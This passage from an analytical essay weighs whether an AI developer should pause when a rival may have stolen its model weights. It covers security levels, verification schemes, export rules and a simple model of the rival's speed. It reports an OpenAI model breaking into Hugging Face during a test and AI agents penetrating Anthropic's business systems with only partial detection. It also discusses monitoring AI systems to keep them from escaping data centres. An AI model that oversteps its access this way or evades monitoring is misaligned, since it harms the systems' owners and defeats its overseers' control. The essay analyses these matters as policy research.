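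In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral drew attention to the problem when it announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was testing under a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary data, internal communications and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems but said the agents never reached its source code or model weights. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security and had not disclosed all its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

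The test involved sales and HR systems, where a company doesn't keep its weights, so it gives little direct evidence about how hard the weights would be to steal. Anthropic's account of its response is more relevant to hidden theft. The company said its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest.

In the other incident, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, allegedly to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors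 did not explain in the complaint what the recordings were for. The case may not involve a foreign state, and a recorded conversation can reveal algorithmic secrets but not a file of weights.

Competitors are also targeting the models from outside. Vicens and Baptista (2026) report in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that in September Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of hacking attempts aimed at extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists one case of illicit distillation involving the company's strongest classes of model. Distillation does not give a rival the weights, but the attempts show that someone wants the model's capabilities.

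Attackers are improving as well. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) covers another Anthropic finding from that month. RAND defines its levels by what an attacker can do, regardless of who the attacker is. Stopping a criminal group whose AI tools give it the abilities of a state would therefore require level 4, so a company that stays at level 3 can become less safe as attackers improve.

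There is no public evidence that anyone took weights in either of the October incidents, or that a state has stolen the weights of a leading American model. This is limited reassurance because, according to RAND, the most advanced intrusions typically last for years before anyone discovers them, and many never become public. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described a campaign in which hackers, probably Russian, had undetected access to US government departments and large technology companies for about 14 months. An intrusion of that length could begin well before a five-month pause and continue after it ended.

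### If the copy has already gone

Better security cannot retrieve a stolen copy. If the rival took the weights a week before the pause, as in the example at the start, the leader could reach level 5 on the first day and the rival would still have its copy. The leader would have diverted effort from safety research to guard a model that was no longer secret. This is the most serious problem with making security the first task of a pause.

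Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival already has its model. If the rival does not, weak security leaves a nearly 30% chance of theft during the pause, so the total is about 50%. If Greenblatt's standard applied from the first day, the total would be about 33%. That is a large improvement, but security during the pause cannot bring the total below 30%. The real improvement would also be smaller, because the leader could not reach level 5 on the first day.

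Security work can still help after a theft. It can keep the rival from taking anything further, including the results of the pause and the next model. How much this matters depends on how far the rival can get with one copy and its own chips. Security work may also uncover the earlier theft, since RAND's measures from level 3 upwards include regular searches for signs that someone has already broken in. A leader that finds such signs can stop planning around its apparent lead. But a search that finds nothing should reassure it only slightly, because skilled intruders can stay hidden for a long time.

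The objection therefore leaves most of Aschenbrenner's case intact but changes when his advice applies. The leader has to secure the weights before it trains a model worth stealing, and if it cannot do so in time, it should delay training that model, which is also a slowdown but comes earlier than the one in the roadmap. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest something similar for companies with bad security, though out of fear of misalignment rather than Aschenbrenner's wish to preserve the American lead.

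### Whether theft is a reason to race

Aschenbrenner presented the race as a disaster that security could prevent. The possibility that a rival already has the model rules out a pause only if the rival could win with the stolen copy, the leader could beat it by racing, and the leader's victory would be enough better than the rival's to justify a more dangerous system.

There is some reason to think the rival would be careless. Ladish points out that most alignment plans depend on a cautious developer, and that an organisation willing to steal a model is unlikely to follow its victim's safety procedures. So a rival's victory could be very dangerous. But judging by the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a hurried leader might not be much safer.

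Racing also fails if the leader has not stopped the leak. A company that knows its model was stolen but not how may train a stronger model and have that one stolen too, in which case racing will have sped up both sides. Even a leader determined to win would first have to secure its next model, which means a delay because present defences are inadequate.

The argument is too broad when a leader has no evidence of theft. A leader can never rule out a hidden theft, so if the possibility alone justified racing, no company should ever pause, and a rival could keep its competitors racing without stealing anything. The leader needs to estimate how likely theft is and how much it would help the rival. It should also be wary of its own motives, since a company that wants to keep scaling for commercial reasons will find the threat of theft a convenient justification.

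Racing makes most sense for a leader that has good evidence of a theft, has a secure next model, can outpace the rival, and thinks the danger from a hurried system is low. Few companies could meet the security condition today. Someone who fears a Chinese victory about as much as an AI takeover will accept weaker evidence of theft. A government that believed the evidence would have less need to race than a company, because it can more easily put pressure on the rival.

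## The case that only limits binding on rivals can help

A leader that pauses, races or secures its weights still does not know what its rival has. Some researchers conclude that a company's own lead cannot give it enough time for alignment, and that the time must come from limits that also bind its rivals.

Hidden theft makes this view stronger, because a limit on chips and large data centres applies to whoever owns them, whatever files they hold.

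### Plan A: a verified deal between the US and China

In Plan A, the main scenario of *AI 2040*, the US and China agree in the late 2020s to slow AI development. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, a decade later than it otherwise would have. *AI 2040* offers this as a recommendation and makes no claim that it will happen. The scenario gives the US unusually wise leaders but has every other country act in its own interest, so the deal must hold even if each side expects the other to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes the main steps:

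1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They trace existing chips, mostly to giant data centres that are hard to hide and otherwise through sales records. The planners expect to find 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and both countries raise it by the same amount at the same time.

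Companies would keep building and selling AI under the ceiling. They would publish their research but keep their model weights private. In the mid-2030s everybody would stop at models about as capable as the best human experts and use them for alignment research.

These rules would reduce what a rival could gain by stealing the leader's weights. In the July interview, published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that open research and a slower pace would naturally let other companies and countries catch up. The planners want this because they do not want a few chief executives or one president to control the strongest AI. A rival that already has a comparable model and can read how the leader built its own would gain little from the theft.

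The measures meant to stop AI systems from escaping the licensed data centres would also make the weights harder for people to steal. Network connections would be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices.

Kokotajlo also wants the deal to be reversible, so the two countries would agree to destroy any data centres built since the deal if it collapsed. Otherwise, the world might by then have ten or a hundred times as much compute, and a new race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped.

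### A halt before the dangerous model exists

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping much earlier in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that considers alignment very difficult. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the US and China would halt progress before anyone built a model that could automate AI research, and might maintain the halt for decades.

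As its main limit, the coalition would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, and supervise those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed at the precision common in training, they would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

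Better algorithms would gradually weaken this limit. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer would need less than half a percent of the original amount after five years. The coalition would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. It would enforce the ban through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, since probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

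If the halt came before anyone had trained a model capable of automating AI research, there would be no such model to steal. The leader in the example at the start has already trained one, so for that leader the halt would come too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a model exists, an agreement has to control the running of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures than their draft contains.

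### Deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states might restrain each other without a treaty. If one state came close to superintelligence, others would have reason to fear it whether or not it kept control of its AI. They could threaten to sabotage the project by covertly disrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, damaging its data centres. The three compare this to nuclear deterrence.

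*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* sets out the hope that development would slow down, leaving more time for alignment work, if no country could build superintelligence without provoking sabotage. Each country would then have to proceed on terms the others could accept.

Deterrence doesn't require inspectors, but states have to know when to act. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that knowing this is harder than supporters of deterrence acknowledge. Hidden theft makes it harder still, because a state watching for a large new training run would miss a rival that had copied somebody else's model. The state might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one and start a war over it.

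### What a verifier would have to see

Plan A and the MIRI proposal both rely on inspection. The hardest case for either is a government that joins the agreement while secretly holding a stolen copy of the model. Inspectors would be very unlikely to find the file, so they would have to account for the chips that could run it.

| Where the rival runs the stolen copy | What inspectors would have to establish |
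|---|---|
| In a declared data centre, under the name of a permitted model | Which model did each piece of work |
| In a declared data centre, off the record | What every chip there was doing |
| In a secret data centre | Where all the chips that factories have made are now |
| On many small clusters | Who owns chips in quantities too small to attract attention |

Rules about total compute use would not catch the stolen copy in a declared data centre. Suppose a country promised to use most of its compute for running models and little for training them. A stolen copy doing AI research would count as a running model, so the country's totals would still match its promise. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a check in which the data centre commits in advance to a record of its work, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the computations on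 machines that both sides trust. If the permitted model does not reproduce the recorded output, another model may have produced it. A small sample can be enough. If 1% of the records were false and inspectors checked 500 at random, they would have less than a 1% chance of missing every false one.

This equipment is not ready. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that inspectors could verify compliance with data-centre rules within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A is one to two years away. Even one year is more than twice as long as a five-month pause.

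Even good checks at declared sites reveal nothing about chips that were never there. To find those chips, inspectors would need production and sales records, power data, informants and satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with company announcements about them and found inconsistencies. Satellites can help find large buildings, but they cannot show which model is running inside.

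Plan A accepts that China might hide 1.5% of its chips from inspectors. In one version of the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has 200 million. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because AI progress depends heavily on compute. But the deal in Plan A begins when companies are only on the brink of automating AI research. A rival that had already stolen a model that can automate it would start further ahead, and may need far less than a decade.

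Small clusters are a particular problem with a stolen copy, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, whereas copies of a finished model can run separately. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. The MIRI proposal's limits are aimed at training, so it might let a rival run a stolen model on 16 chips without monitoring, and do the same at a hundred other sites.

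Chips that need permission to run would help with both hidden data centres and small clusters. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip, so that an owner could not easily disable them all. Each block would check for a valid licence, and a fresh random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. Smuggled chips would stop working when their licences ran out, wherever they were. The design would not affect chips already in use or chips that a rival made in its own factories without the blocks.

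Plan A's openness would also let a covert project read the latest research without stealing it. Partly for this reason, the planners want progress to come mainly from more chips rather than better algorithms.

### Whether AI can help before it becomes too dangerous

Supporters of a controlled slowdown and supporters of a full halt agree on many of these mechanisms, but they disagree about whether AI can do useful alignment work while it is still weak enough to be safe.

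Plan A assumes that AI can help with alignment research. Its safety case for models up to the level of top human experts does not require them to be aligned. The plan would confine them to data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers could do it in a few years if they were honest and thought a hundred times as fast as people.

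Scher and colleagues are sceptical about those conditions. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. The systems would also have to be aligned already or do good work despite being misaligned, and it is hard to be confident of either. They concede the approach might succeed, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

People who favour a controlled slowdown worry that a halt would not last. In several war games they have run, international agreements often broke down. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the world might have gained little extra alignment research. Supporters of a halt answer that an international body could allow careful development later, once somebody had made a credible case for its safety.

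One reader responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A by suggesting that the chip factories and many existing chips be destroyed, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. One of the planners thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but noted that a covert project with 100,000 chips could gain a larger advantage if everybody else stopped. The reader replied that hidden chips would wear out in about five years. A hidden AI would also have fewer resources to use than under Plan A, where it might take over some of the vast numbers of chips and robots.

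I think a past theft favours Plan A slightly on this point.

Under a halt, the stolen copy could remain the strongest model in the world, while under Plan A the declared models would eventually overtake it. The first few years would still be risky under either plan, because inspectors would not yet have found most of the chips.

### Whether one company's pause would matter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a test. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, and only if its staff and chips didn't go elsewhere. He thinks they would more likely move to competitors and speed them up, while the most safety-conscious company lost its influence. He would prefer companies to say publicly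 that they will slow down if their competitors do, and to lobby for an agreement.

The estimate does not apply directly to Plan C, because the leader in that plan keeps its staff and chips and later rejoins the race. But if Alexander is right, the pause would delay the rival very little. Scher and colleagues guess that even a pause by the whole US might gain only around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US-Chinese pause that left out other countries might gain a couple of years.

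There is also reason to doubt that a company would pause. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It could still choose to pause, but it gave up the promise before it had a model that could replace its researchers, which is when Plan C asks a company to stop.

Companies seem more willing to consider slowing down together. Later that July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A single company can also stop briefly. Sam Altman said OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face incident, though he did not make clear whether the pause covered all its models.

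### Objections to Plan A, and the private pause as a fallback

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two governments can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about which of them should be ahead. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. These concessions make the deal attractive to Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the US kept a decisive lead, China would see the deal as containment. Inspectors could verify compliance, but that would not help the two governments agree on terms.

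Readers of Plan A raised other political doubts. One pointed out that a deal could enrich China as a whole while reducing the power of the leaders who would have to sign it. Another replied that losing the race would put those leaders in greater danger. A third thought a frightened US government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands under a treaty.

Some of the criticism concerns the open research. If somebody discovered how to train a very powerful model on a few chips and published the method, limits on large data centres would stop working everywhere at once. The planners answer that companies will invest less in new algorithms if they have to give them away, but one of them has accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithms would have to come from regulation.

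The planners put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. They wrote Plan C for a world in which no such deal exists. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, Plan C could also guide a US government that was willing to regulate its own companies but unwilling either to lose to China or to sabotage it. A leader in that world can only pause alone or carry on, because nobody is offering a binding agreement. Alexander expects a coordinated slowdown to take a long time to arrange, and warns that governments will be too late if they wait to start until AI has reached the critical point.

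## How fast a rival could advance with a stolen copy

In the example at the start, a rival copied the leader's model a week before the leader's five-month pause. If the rival could only run the copy, the two would be about level when the pause ended. If it could use the copy to build a better model, the leader would be behind by an amount that depends on the rival's other resources.

### What the weights give and what they leave out

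A rival with enough chips can use a stolen model immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report on weights, points out that the rival can run the model, retrain it and profit from it without doing any research first. Unlike a paying customer, the rival can retrain the model to remove the leader's safety training and work with the rival's own software, then use many copies for AI research, though it also inherits any hidden flaws.

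Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* reviews the reasons someone might steal a model, most of which have little to do with the race. A thief could use the model for surveillance or weapons development without safeguards, sell the file to another state, or publish it out of conviction. Selling access to the model would earn little, because the victim has more chips and could undercut the thief.

The relevant motive for theft is to obtain a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country could use it to catch up, much as Aschenbrenner feared. The country would have good reason to keep its copy secret, since a developer can recognise its own model if a rival offers it to the public. For instance, the developer could train the model in advance to respond to a secret passphrase.

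A thief learns little from the weights about how to build the next model. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture (how the model's parts fit together) but not much else. The thief would still lack what Aschenbrenner called algorithmic secrets and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. A good insight can improve several generations of models, while the stolen model will soon be out of date.

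Companies evidently value this knowledge. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

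A thief might still extract some of this knowledge by questioning the model, if the developer trained it on internal documents. Banerjee treats this as an exception, but it could well apply to the leader in the example, because a company that wants a model to do its researchers' jobs has good reason to train it on their code and notes. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has already stolen many of the developer's other secrets.

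Insights are harder to guard than weights. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The AI Futures Project also seems to consider insights the easier target. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says that if a US company soon trains a model that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

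A stolen insight is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. The stolen copy in the example would help with some of these shortages, because it can do nearly all the work of the leader's own researchers.

| What the rival needs to build a better model | Do the weights contain it? | Could the stolen copy help supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capable researchers | Yes, in the form of the model | Yes, as many as the rival's chips can run |
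| Training code and tools | No | Largely, by writing them |
| Training data | No | Partly, by generating and filtering it |
| Unpublished methods | Only what the model learned in training | Partly, by rediscovering them through experiments |
| Staff who know how to get good work from the model | No | Partly, but people would still have to learn by using it |
| Chips | No | No, at least not within a few months |

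A rival with a stolen copy would need time to learn to use it as well as the leader does. The leader's staff have learned where the model makes mistakes and which tasks they can trust it with, while the rival's staff would be new to it. But the more capable the stolen model, the less these gaps matter, and the more the rival's speed depends on its chips.

### The rival's share of the chips

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a mixed stock of chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total above 15 million in January 2026. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents or slightly more, which is fewer than any one of the top US cloud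 companies owned.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that Anthropic had far fewer than OpenAI, but probably more than 1 million.

If the leader were OpenAI, a Chinese state project that took every chip owned by a Chinese company would have about 44% as much compute as OpenAI. A project that took a little under half of those chips would have 340,000, or 20% as much compute as OpenAI. The smaller figure is more plausible for a secret project, because people would notice if taking more chips shut down much of China's commercial AI industry.

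These numbers are a year old, and OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the two preceding years. China's share of the world's compute had been falling. If both trends continued through 2026, the rival's share would now be lower.

But comparing total compute can make the rival look weaker than it is. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. A secret project has no customers, so it could use all 340,000 for research. It would then have 40% of OpenAI's research compute, though only 20% of its total compute. The leader could bring the rival's share of research compute back to about 20% by cutting off most of its customers, and Greenblatt has suggested that companies will come close to doing this once AI can automate their research.

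### The new limit on chips in overseas data centres

Chinese companies also use chips they don't own. Suppliers already needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company, even outside China, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Chinese companies could get around this requirement by renting time on someone else's chips in another country.

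On 19 November 2026 a new US rule restricted such rentals. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, said it was meant to stop companies from using remote access in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips covered by US export law needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.
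- The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.
- The limit covers a single data centre or several that operate as one through a network.
- A data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
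- Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, unless they are for a qualifying US company.

Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, reacted within days by dropping a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which has not yet happened.

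The rule would affect a secret state project mostly indirectly. Such a project is unlikely to put a stolen model in a commercial data centre abroad, where the operator might discover it. But if Chinese companies lose their overseas chips, they will need more of the chips in China, so the government will have to do more damage to its own industry to equip the project.

The US also loosened its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a rule under which the government reviews some exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. Any chips that China gets this way could go directly to a secret project.

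The threshold restricts training more than use, as do the limits in the MIRI proposal. At 16 chips per copy, 760 H100s could hold 47 copies of a model with a trillion weights.

### A simple model of the rival's speed

Suppose the leader and the rival have the same model, and the rival has a share c of the leader's compute. A simple way to estimate the rival's research speed, s, relative to the leader's is

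s = c^k

where k measures how much extra compute helps. If k is 1, five times as many chips make research five times as fast. If k is 0.5, they make it about 2.2 times as fast, and if k is 0.3, about 1.6 times. If k were 0, chips would not matter at all, and the rival would keep up with any number of them.

The table uses OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents as the leader's compute.

| Rival's H100-equivalents | c | s if k = 1 | s if k = 0.5 | s if k = 0.3 |
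|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| 170,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 340,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 750,000 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

With 340,000 chips, the rival would do as much AI development during a five-month pause as the leader could have done in one to three months. The choice of k affects this estimate more than doubling the number of chips does, and it largely determines how long the leader can safely pause.

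A rival with an s below 1 could still advance quickly, because s compares it with a leader that AI has already made much faster at research. Larsen gives a range of 5 to 100 times for that acceleration at the threshold where the roadmap would pause. If the acceleration is 10 times, a rival with an s of 0.45 would advance 4.5 times as fast as the leader did when people did the research. In five months, it would make progress that would have taken the leader more than 22 months at the old pace.

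The formula treats s as constant, but the rival may be slow in the first weeks while it rebuilds the leader's tools. If rebuilding took a month, a five-month pause would give the rival only four months of real progress. Later it may go faster than the formula predicts, because each better model it builds can speed up the next round of research. The leader doesn't get this speedup while it is paused.

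### Whether compute limits research done by AI

A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute can run about a fifth as many copies of the model, each working at roughly the leader's speed if the chips are similar. If research consists mainly of steps that must follow one another, having fewer copies slows the rival only a little, and k is low. The rival can also drop its least promising experiments first, so cutting four-fifths of them may reduce its progress by much less than four-fifths.

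On the other hand, AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the value of some ideas only becomes clear in large training runs. Even clever researchers spend their time waiting if they have too few chips. In that case, k would be close to 1, and it might exceed 1 for a while if the rival had too few chips for the decisive experiments.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *The 4 most likely ways for AI to take over* (2025), Greenblatt said it was possible that AI research "bottlenecks extremely hard on compute". Greenblatt's median guess at the time was that fully automated research would go about 20 times as fast, with a one-in-four chance that it would barely speed up. Greenblatt also guessed that a company that had automated its research would use a fifth of its chips to run the AI workers, three-fifths to run experiments and a fifth to train large models. If that is about right, the rival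 mainly lacks the ability to run experiments.

Evidence from 2026 makes the pessimistic case look less likely. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating.

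METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If progress rose with the square root of research labour, for example, employees would have to be almost three times as productive to speed it up that much.

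The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier they had put its chance below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

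Some of the forecasts assume that compute won't limit progress. A toy model by Tom Davidson that Lifland and colleagues cite predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain a runaway advance. Because the model depends on that assumption, its prediction isn't evidence that compute won't limit progress.

METR's study is better evidence, but it still provides little information about k. It shows how much Anthropic gained from better AI workers while it had a great many chips, whereas we need to know how much a rival would lose by running the same workers on far fewer. The two questions are related, because a company that had reached a hard limit on experiments would have gained less from better workers. But Anthropic's AI workers and experiments both depend on its large stock of chips, and nobody can tell from its overall speed how it would have done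 with a fifth of them. The redactions make this even harder for outsiders to judge.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the compute and budget for training. If a developer with a tenth of the compute could advance as fast as the leaders, k would be close to zero, but DeepSeek's results don't show this because it was following others. Staying close behind a leader takes less compute than advancing without one, as a rival would have to do once it overtook a paused leader.

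The AI Futures Project's estimates of what would happen if the US halted are a closer comparison. As described earlier, they imply that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. If China, with 20% of the relevant compute, now advances about as fast as the US, those speeds correspond to a k between 0.25 and 0.7. This is only a rough check, since the estimates are guesses and concern a China without a stolen model.

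Moonshot's forecast could also help measure k if the company disclosed how much of its compute is overseas. Doubling the time between releases halves its speed. That would take a loss of half its chips if k is 1, three-quarters if k is 0.5, and about nine-tenths if k is 0.3.

This evidence does not yet rule out any value from 0.3 to 1. The findings that make a pause look more urgent also make it look riskier after a theft. If compute severely limits research, everybody would progress more slowly and a rival short of chips would gain little from a stolen copy. If AI workers can make up for scarce chips, a dangerous system may be close and that rival would gain much more from the copy.

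### One theft or a steady supply

The model above assumes that the rival steals once and then works independently, whereas the case for matching a rival's pace assumed that the rival depends on stealing each new AI model.

The next table compares them after five months, in months of the leader's normal progress. An independent rival has an s of 0.45, and a dependent one 0.05. A rival that steals repeatedly takes the leader's newest model just before the five months end.

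| Rival | If the leader pauses | If the leader keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Steals once, then works independently | Rival is 2.2 months ahead | Leader is 2.8 months ahead |
| Depends on repeated theft | Rival is about a week ahead | The two are level, with much stronger models |
| Works independently and also steals repeatedly | Rival is 2.2 months ahead | The two are level, with much stronger models |

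A pause lets the independent rival overtake the leader, but it nearly halts the dependent rival, which has almost nothing new to steal. Continuing keeps the leader ahead of the independent rival but lets the dependent one steal five months of progress that it could not have made alone.

The third kind of rival is the worst for the leader, because the leader would lose its lead by pausing and still not gain one by racing. Better security would turn this rival into the first kind, but that would help only if the leader did not pause.

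It is hard to say how often a thief could steal from the same company. Banerjee suggests that a thief might have only one chance, because the company would tighten its security after a theft, but would not be surprised if there were many. A company that doesn't notice a theft has no reason to tighten its security in response, so in that respect a rival that has stolen one model undetected is in a good position to steal the next.

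The leader cannot easily tell which kind of rival it faces. But the model in the example can do research almost alone, so a rival with enough chips may need to steal only one copy. The leader should therefore probably expect an independent rival.

### Rivals that come close without theft

A rival can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. According to The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February 2026 of doing this illicitly with Claude.

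Moonshot's Kimi K3 renewed the dispute in July. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes it as approaching the performance of leading US systems despite the company's comparatively limited compute. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model and used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. If Kratsios is right, Kimi K3 owes more to American models and chips, and less to independent research, than its reputation suggests.

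Distillation gives a rival less than theft does. The rival needs its own base model, a large number of answers from the leader's model and enough chips to train on them. Like repeated theft, distillation works best while the leader keeps producing better models.

American companies have been getting better at preventing distillation. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the release was delayed, which one of The Business Times' sources blamed partly on these safeguards. The company expected to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. If so, the company has kept making progress of its own even as distillation has become harder.

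The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is still the most useful figure for the US lead over China. Even without theft, a five-month pause might therefore use up most of a US company's visible lead. It might not use up all of it, because Chinese progress would probably slow once there was less to copy.

Banerjee argues that stolen weights are worth less when models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind the best. That holds while AI advances at an ordinary pace. Once a model makes research ten times as fast, two months of the leader's work equal 20 months at the old pace, and a rival that had been close behind would have far more to gain from stealing the model.

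## How much safety a few months of automated research can buy

During the pause, the leader uses the model for safety research while the rival uses the same model for AI development. With a fifth of the leader's chips, and under moderate assumptions about how much chips matter, the rival could make as much progress in five months as would previously have taken nearly two years. The leader has more chips, but its safety research will gain less from the model if alignment is harder to automate than AI development. The most direct evidence on this comes from two experiments at Anthropic in 2026, both on problems that a computer can score.

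### Alignment problems that come with a score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave ten well-known alignment failures to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to retrain small, freely available models so that they failed less often. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each of them repeated the same steps:

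1. The agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how well it worked.
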